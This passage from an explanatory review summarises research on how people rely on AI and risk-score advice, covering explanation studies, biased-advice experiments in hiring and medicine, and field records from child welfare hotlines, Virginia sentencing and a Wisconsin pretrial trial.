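Feedback increased this weight by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The explanations increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, which in most comparisons could have been due to chance. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reliably raise trust. But all four estimates were positive, so a small effect is more plausible than none.

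Neither kind of explanation made people's final estimates clearly more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was smaller and could have been due to chance. One reason is that feedback made some people overreact. The share of revisions that went past the model's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, gives the example of someone who starts at 25%, sees the model's estimate of 50% and then answers 75%. That person's weight of advice is (75 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25), or 2.

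People were also more likely to go against the model if following it had made an earlier estimate worse. This was often a mistake, because one bad result is weak evidence against a model that is right four times out of five.

Differences in design may explain why extra information clearly increased agreement in the bar exam experiment but not here. Ahn and colleagues had people commit to an estimate before seeing the model's, which gave them something to compare it with. Their participants also saw one or two simple charts at most, while the fullest bar exam display combined accuracy statistics, several charts and other people's results. The speed-dating model was also generally better than the participants, so trusting it more was usually sensible. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have exposed a biased model.

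### When explanations improve decisions

The kind of explanation can matter more than whether there is one. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared charts of contributing factors with examples of similar cases. When predicting income, people were right 61.1% of the time without AI, 60.6% with AI and the charts, and 71.1% with AI and the examples. When classifying biographies, they were right 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2% of the time, respectively. The charts made people rely on the AI more whether it was right or wrong, while the examples helped them follow correct advice without losing accuracy when the AI was wrong.

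Examples may help because they let people compare a prediction with a case they can judge. But the advantage did not hold up in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). In that experiment, people who saw examples were more likely than people who saw charts to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. They were also less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Similar cases can even hide a model's rule, as they did in the bar exam display.

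If some explanations help and others harm, their average effect could be close to zero. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

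People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either result.

| Comparison | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

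Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations, but the table does not justify going that far. The experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, models and participants, which could hide a modest benefit or harm. The analysis put all explanations in one category, so a chart that exposed a bias counted the same as one that obscured it with too much detail. The results still give good reason not to expect that adding an explanation will, by itself, improve decisions.

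Explanations look more helpful in an update that covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. Compared with working alone, people improved more with AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). People working with AI still did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed this comparison.

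The researchers treat the link with explanations as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have had other advantages. A chatbot's explanation may help more than a chart because a user can check a worked solution line by line. But a written explanation can also support a wrong answer, as it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

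People's ability to use an explanation may depend on how much they know about the task. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for two tasks and got opposite results. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone classified birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation that names the deciding factor will mainly help users who already know whether that factor should count.

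## Experiments in which the AI's advice is biased

In principle, biased advice is easier to correct than advice that goes wrong at random, because its errors follow a pattern that a user might spot. Researchers have tested whether people do correct it by building biases into advice about job applicants, patients and images, then comparing people's decisions with and without the advice.

### Racially biased advice about job applicants

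In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to act as recruiters. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth had experience in the wrong occupation, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled each candidate's race. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

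Participants filled the first vacancy without advice. For the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI model but that the researchers had set in advance. Neutral advice recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates at a rate taken from real systems or, in a mirrored version, favoured the other group at that rate. The researchers had found the rate by having three language models rank résumés for the high-status jobs, where white candidates took about 74% of the top places.

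Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to choose both candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose both white candidates, based on 1,526 decisions.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate, favouring white candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
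| Severe, favouring white candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderate, favouring the other group | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Severe, favouring the other group | 0.09 | 0.14 |

People showed no clear racial preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they tended to favour whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, they favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

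At least one candidate from the other group always got an interview, so a probability of 0.90 does not mean that severe advice almost shut that group out. For high-status jobs, the figures imply that severe advice in favour of white candidates raised a white man's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% and lowered the chance of a man from the other group from about 75% to 55%.

### Choosing between equal candidates

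Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the four qualified candidates hard to tell apart. Forty people had rated a larger set of work histories, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. When the AI recommended two of the four, participants could accept both and pick either of the others as the third without lowering the quality of the shortlist. This would be sensible for anyone who thought the AI was even slightly informative. The experiment shows that biased advice can influence choices between similarly qualified candidates, but not that people would follow it over a clearly better candidate.

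Participants also had little chance to detect the bias. A system that chose two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two from the same group one time in three, and each person saw only three sets of recommendations, including the neutral one. Participants also received no warning about bias, which other researchers tested as a remedy in 2026. People followed even the severe bias, the most obvious one in the experiment, about nine times out of ten for high-status jobs, although Wilson said in a University of Washington article that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

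A bias that only breaks ties can still do a lot of harm, because employers often have to choose between similar candidates. It is also hard for a reviewer to catch, because each recommendation is defensible when the candidates are equal, and the unfairness appears only when someone counts recommendations by group. Yet many employers treat human review as the safeguard. Wilson cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

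An experiment could measure how strongly the biased advice influences people by giving better résumés to the candidates it disfavours. If people overruled the advice as soon as they could see a gap in qualifications, they would be using it only as a tie-breaker. If they overruled it only when the gap was large, they would be deferring to it at the expense of better candidates.

### People who thought little of the advice

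Participants later rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who rated them as poor had still largely followed them. For high-status jobs, advice severely biased against white candidates made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

People who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by 4 points on average when severely biased advice matched racial stereotypes, such as by recommending only white men for high-status jobs. When it contradicted the stereotypes, they changed their choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. Participants may also have been happy to favour a disadvantaged group once an AI had suggested it. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, which found no sign that hiring experience, or having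 heard about AI in hiring, affected people's choices.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which employers use in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words or pictures when two categories, such as white people and high status, share a response key. Participants who happened to take the test before screening, rather than after, shifted their choices by about 13 points towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs.

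The evidence for this shift is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but no direct comparison between two groups was significant. The University of Washington's statement that "bias dropped 13%" is therefore too strong. The result also concerns which candidates people favoured, not how often they followed the AI. If the AI favours Black candidates for high-status jobs, a shift towards those candidates brings people closer to its advice.

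### Biased predictions about hospital patients

Medical advice can usually be checked against a right answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. They judged two patients without AI and were right on 73% of these assessments.

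For six more patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's score for each diagnosis. The predictions were standard for three of these patients and biased for the other three. The study's registration, reproduced on the clinical trials site Syfrah, describes the biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was at least 30, and a third for COPD if software had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard.

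About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation whenever a score was above 50. The explanation was a heat map laid over the X-ray to show which areas had most affected the prediction. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy, with the change from the 73% baseline in brackets.

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

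The 11.3-point fall understates how strongly the biased scores misled people, because it is an average over three diagnoses and the scores were biased for only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on that one fell by about 34 points.

The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, reports that the fall came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients didn't have. This fits the design, since all three models erred by predicting disease. Bias can also make a model underestimate risk. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that rates women's risk of heart failure too low because it learned from data in which doctors had underdiagnosed the condition in women. The experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would catch that kind of error more often.

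### Why the heat maps didn't help

The researchers expected the heat maps to expose the bias. For the pneumonia example, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so the map highlighted bones instead of lungs. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the map for the heart failure model highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and was surprised that they seemed to have no effect.

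Every clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, but to use the map they also had to conclude that colour over a collarbone meant the model was measuring something other than pneumonia, and then discard a score they had already seen. A clinician who took the colour for a technical quirk would have had no reason to discard the score.

With biased predictions, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heat maps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done slight harm, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The interval excludes full recovery, which regulators would need if they relied on heat maps as a safeguard.

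The tie-breaker objection doesn't apply here, because the patients' records contained evidence against the wrong diagnoses. But the clinicians saw only three patients with biased scores, in an online survey. In a hospital, they might notice over several months that the model gave nearly every elderly patient a high pneumonia score. The study also had no group that saw as many errors scattered at random, so it can't show that biased errors mislead clinicians more than random ones. Bias clearly changes who suffers the errors, as the lopsided model illustrated.

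### Errors that remain after the advice stops

Biased advice may also change how people judge cases after they stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which a biased algorithm influenced how both experts and non-experts chose to respond to mental health emergencies. Vicente and Matute wanted to know whether people would repeat an AI's mistakes once they no longer had its advice.

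Researchers invented a disease and a simple rule for diagnosing it. Participants saw images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. The rule was reversed for the rest. Everyone had to pass a practice round to continue. Some participants then saw a supposed AI's diagnosis above each image. The diagnosis was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light, and right for every other mixture.

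In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten of this 40/60 type. Students with the AI got 2.2 of the ten wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The next two experiments recruited people online and added a second phase. The table shows the share of 40/60 samples that each group got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
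| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After people stopped receiving the AI's advice, they kept making the same mistake it had made. In Experiment 2, their error rate halved but was still more than three times that of people who had never received its advice. In Experiment 3, it hardly fell. They got nearly all the other mixtures right, so general carelessness doesn't explain the result.

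The last row shows that practising without the AI didn't protect people from its bias later. Participants who had just classified 93% of these samples correctly by themselves then got 37% of them wrong with the AI. Noticing mistakes wasn't enough to protect them either, since about 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had the AI and needed time to resume, or they may have learned a new rule from it. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells support the second explanation. The instructions didn't cover these samples, and the AI had never classified one. In Experiment 3, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people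 who hadn't yet used it. Inattention alone would lead to more guessing, but it wouldn't explain why the guesses leaned in that direction.

Participants may have learned this rule because they reasonably decided that the AI knew where the boundary between healthy and diseased tissue lay. They had been told nothing about how it worked, and it was right on about five samples out of six in the first phase of Experiment 2. But the instructions had given them an explicit rule, and by that rule the AI was wrong every time.

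Error rates also varied widely between people. In the first phase of Experiment 2, the AI group's mean error rate was 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 points, which suggests that some people adopted the bias almost completely and others hardly at all. The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would last a day.

### How a small human bias grows

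*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied how a bias can pass from people to a model and back. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and said whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

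The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Training rewards a model for matching its labels, and when the picture gives few clues to the label, the best guess is whichever label is more common. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on two other sets of labels, each biased by three percentage points towards "more sad". The model's bias was also three points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Unreliable labels, such as arrest records, could therefore turn a slight bias into a large one.

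New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw an answer from the model or from another person, and could change their own. The other people had learned from the same first set of answers as the model. Glickman and Sharot also varied the label, so some participants thought the model's answers came from a person, and others thought a person's answers came from an AI. Each of the four versions had 50 participants.

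| Real source of the answers | Source that participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

People changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed the other answer came from an AI rather than from another online participant. They received the same answers under different labels, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute over the Pakistani physicians. The result supports the view that people defer to AI because it is AI, at least when judging faces. But a doctor might give a colleague's opinion much more weight than people here gave another participant's.

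The last column measures the bias that people learned. It counts only their first answers, which they gave before seeing anyone else's opinion of the same faces. When participants knew they were dealing with the AI, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. When they knew they were dealing with a person, the share did not clearly increase.

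The real source of the answers affected this learned bias more than the label did. The label changed how quickly the bias grew, but its overall effect was not significant. The model answered "more sad" 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people, so participants learned a stronger bias from its answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would learn more bias from an AI than from an equally biased person.

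### Learning from accurate and inaccurate advice

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. One algorithm was always right and another was about 25 percentage points too high on average.

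People's own estimates rose by about 2 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate one. Both effects were small but grew with practice. In longer follow-ups, in which each person used only one algorithm, estimates ended up 5 points too high with the biased algorithm, and errors fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one.

People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. They may have found it easier to credit good advice than to admit that bad advice had changed their minds. Whatever the reason, people who say a biased tool hasn't affected them may be wrong.

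The final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants looked at six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. After participants saw the generated images, the share who chose the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

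This is weaker evidence of harm, because guessing who holds a job is different from deciding who should get it. Participants may also have taken the images as information about real financial managers. But that information was false, since white men make up far less than 85% of the profession in the US and the UK.

### People who correct biased advice

In other hiring studies, people have partly corrected a biased model. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people, mostly from Germany, review an algorithm's scores for applicants to two jobs. Each round included two Turkish applicants, each with an equally qualified German counterpart. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored the Turkish applicants about 10% lower than their counterparts. Participants could raise or lower any score.

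Participants changed the biased scores by an average of 11.8 points per applicant, compared with 9.5 for the unbiased ones. Averaged over both jobs, their changes narrowed the gap between the Turkish applicants and their counterparts by 5.9 points when the scores were biased and by 1.7 points when they weren't. The original penalty was at most 10 points, so participants removed a good part of it. Most of the correction went to one of the two Turkish applicants in each round.

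About 60% of the participants who saw biased scores didn't report the bias, even when asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing a pattern in the errors. These corrections can help those applicants, but the employer gets no warning that the system needs fixing.

These results may differ from those of Wilson and colleagues because people gave their answers in a different way. Wilson's participants had to leave out one of four equally good candidates, so they couldn't treat them all equally. Participants who adjusted scores could give two similar applicants the same score. They also saw numbers, which made it easy to notice that two nearly identical careers had received different ratings. An interface that lets reviewers compare and equalise scores may therefore give them a better chance of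 correcting a bias than one that asks them to accept or reject recommendations.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a similar correction in the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which cover 58,765 vacancies between 2023 and 2025. Jobindex's recruiters can look through candidates recommended by an AI model before searching the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means both were equally likely to be selected.

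| Group of candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| All those contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI had recommended, and the group was most balanced when they combined the AI's list with their own search. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so the difference between the last two rows may reflect which vacancies they used it for. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they could hardly have set out to contact more women. More likely, they judged CVs by different criteria from the model's. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, so it can't show whether the more balanced groups were also better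 suited to the jobs.

People can also resist advice that would benefit a minority. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes a hiring experiment on explainable AI. Participants without recommendations often selected candidates of a foreign race, but participants were less likely to select such a candidate if the AI recommended them. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the reason. If so, people's willingness to overrule an AI, which can correct for a biased model, can also lead them to reject fair recommendations.

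### Advice that fits a stereotype

People might follow biased advice mainly when they share the bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach report that participants were more likely to follow the algorithm's negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but did not defer to the algorithm across the board.

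This finding has two limits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people adhered selectively both to an algorithm's advice and to the same advice from a human expert, so selective adherence may be ordinary prejudice in how people use advice rather than something specific to AI. And when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert.

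The comparison with an expert also helps explain why the results differ from those of Glickman and Sharot, whose participants followed an AI much more readily than a person with no special skill. People may defer to whichever source seems competent, and may rank an AI above a stranger but equal to an expert.

Other evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Wilson's participants followed advice against white candidates about as readily as advice in their favour. Those who called the advice unimportant followed severe advice only when it went against the stereotype, which is the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach used several measures of participants' attitudes towards Turkish people. Only one measure was linked to how much participants changed the scores, in only one of the two hiring rounds, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. However,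 participants with more negative attitudes were less likely to notice the bias.

Even weak selective adherence would be a problem for models that learn from past human decisions. If recruiters have favoured German applicants for years, a model trained on their choices will tend to do the same, and the same recruiters may well review its output. They would find its advice reasonable because it matched their own judgement. If the developer later retrained the model on the decisions they approved, the bias would look like good judgement.

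## Records and case reports from systems in use

Professionals who use models at work make decisions that can send someone to jail or take a child from a parent, whereas participants' answers in the experiments described so far had no such consequences. Records from a child welfare hotline and from courts in two US states suggest that these professionals often overrule a risk score. Reports on the Dutch benefits system and on US policing describe harm to people whom officials wrongly suspected after a model flagged them.

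### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained on the county's referrals, has shown workers a score from 1 to 20. It uses welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records to predict whether each child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. The worker sees the highest score for any child on either prediction. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the system flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

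After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zero, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right. The rest gave workers wrong advice in a real job, which no ethics board would have let researchers do deliberately.

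Workers did not rely only on these scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers may have found a mistaken flag harder to overrule. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. If the 57% is counted as overreliance, it is about as high as the laboratory rates. But workers investigated about 45% of all referrals, so they would probably have investigated many of the mistakenly flagged families without a flag.

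In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found only 41 mistaken flags. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both results are consistent with automation bias, but neither met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

The fault affected families with long records more than others, and their cases may have sounded more worrying on the phone. Workers could therefore have made the right decision without noticing anything odd about the score. The study gives good evidence that they used other information, but weaker evidence that they detected errors.

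The workers using the tool had heard the call, which the model had not processed, and they could open the same records that the faulty queries had misread. Many had also done the job before the tool existed.

The tool displayed a score without reasons or inputs. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how these workers used it. According to a summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the workers had received minimal information about how the tool worked, found it unreliable and made a game of figuring it out together.

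### Disparities with and without the workers

Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often workers investigated different families before and after the launch. They then simulated the county automatically investigating the highest-scoring cases, keeping the total number of investigations the same.

| Share of referrals investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
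|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points both before and after the launch, and would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. Workers responded to scores in much the same way whatever the child's race, so they narrowed the gap by relying on other facts, not by discounting Black families' scores in particular. One worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

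Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* cites an estimate that the county's predictive risk tool cut the gap between Black and white children's removal rates from 4.3% to 1.2% among investigated referrals. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because these figures don't show which children were in danger. The tool may also have affected later decisions differently.

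### Virginia judges and a ticked box

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, hoping to keep the least risky quarter out of jail and prison. The score used a simple points system, based on the records of 1,500 past offenders, to predict whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine points for having been in prison or jail five or more times.

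*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the form that judges saw. If the defendant scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could find the points on the later pages, so they could learn more about this model than most users learn about theirs. But the form didn't show how likely the defendant was to reoffend.

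Judges followed 44% of the recommendations to avoid jail or prison, and kept 16% of defendants without such a recommendation out of jail and prison. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the score cutoff with those just above it. The recommendation made jail or prison about 6 percentage points less likely and sentences about 23% shorter. In a survey they cite, only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and one judge compared using it to going to psychics.

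Many judges had a different aim from the one the model was built for, so overruling it may not show algorithm aversion. They tended to spare young defendants, whom courts have long treated as less culpable, although the model counted youth as a strong sign of risk. At the same score and recommended sentence, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison. A judge who overrules a score for this reason may fully accept it as a prediction.

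When judges overruled scores, they don't seem to have done so because they knew more about the risk. Stevenson and Doleac built a second model that predicted reoffending from more detailed records, and they found no clear link between its predictions and which recommendations judges rejected. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, rejected low scores for families who turned out to need help.

By overruling the score, judges narrowed the age disparity in sentencing but may have widened the racial one. After the launch, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the score, the increase would have been about 15 points. But among defendants without a recommendation for leniency, judges were about 3 points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white ones with similar scores, which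 resembles selective adherence. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities statewide, although these disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score.

The total number of people judges sent to jail or prison hardly changed, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether judges relied too little on the score depends on how one weighs these results.

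### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

A judge who agrees with a score may have reached the same decision independently. Records alone can't show whether the score influenced the decision, because they don't include what the judge would have done without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that could show this.

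In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, using age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Clerks gave the official a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. Information about how the designers built the score was available online.

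*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions in 948 cases with the printout and 943 without it.

| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
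| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw the printout and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't. Most of the agreement therefore wasn't due to reliance on the printout, which on balance moved the decision toward the recommendation in only about one case in 18.

Showing the score did not make the judge more accurate. The researchers could establish this even though nobody finds out when a judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. These hidden errors equal the number of people who would have behaved well if released, minus those of them the judge did release. Because the case number decided which cases came with a printout, the share of people who would have behaved well should be about the same in both groups. That share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate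 from the other's, so they can calculate the difference without knowing either rate.

The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because too many of them were for bail. If so, overruling them was often sensible.

Results from the whole trial were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, providing the printout reduced the share released on a signature from 58% to 45%. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly. The researchers suspect that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. In earlier data, the score appeared to make decisions more lenient for women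 and stricter for high-risk men.

Other courts might do better if their judges followed the scores more often. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release someone, while 22% followed more than 70%. The judges who followed more recommendations released over three times as many defendants, with no difference in reoffending, and had smaller racial gaps in detention. These judges may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that overriding a recommendation is not always healthy scepticism.

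### What it costs to overrule a score

How often people overrule a model also depends on how much trouble it is to do so. Allegheny County, which already required a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, later added default decisions. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software now preselects an investigation for high-risk cases and no investigation for cases that score 12 or less if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override these defaults, but when they leave one in place, the record doesn't show whether they agreed with the score or were too busy to question it.

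Judges in Virginia had to justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but a recommendation for leniency only widened the range of sentences that the guidelines allowed. A judge could therefore imprison a low-risk defendant without explanation, whereas sparing someone prison without such a recommendation could require written reasons. This may partly explain why judges rejected more than half of the recommendations.

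Judges also have reputations to protect, and Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge. The state introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for people convicted of rape then fell by about 24%. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge far more than imprisoning someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a judge can point to a low score as a second opinion if someone given a lenient sentence reoffends.

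A judge who uses a score as political cover, or an overworked official who accepts every score, may not trust the scores at all. Laws that require human oversight can fail under such pressures even if every reviewer understands the model's weaknesses, because they lack the time or authority to act on what they know.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) notes that most were from low-income families and that the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

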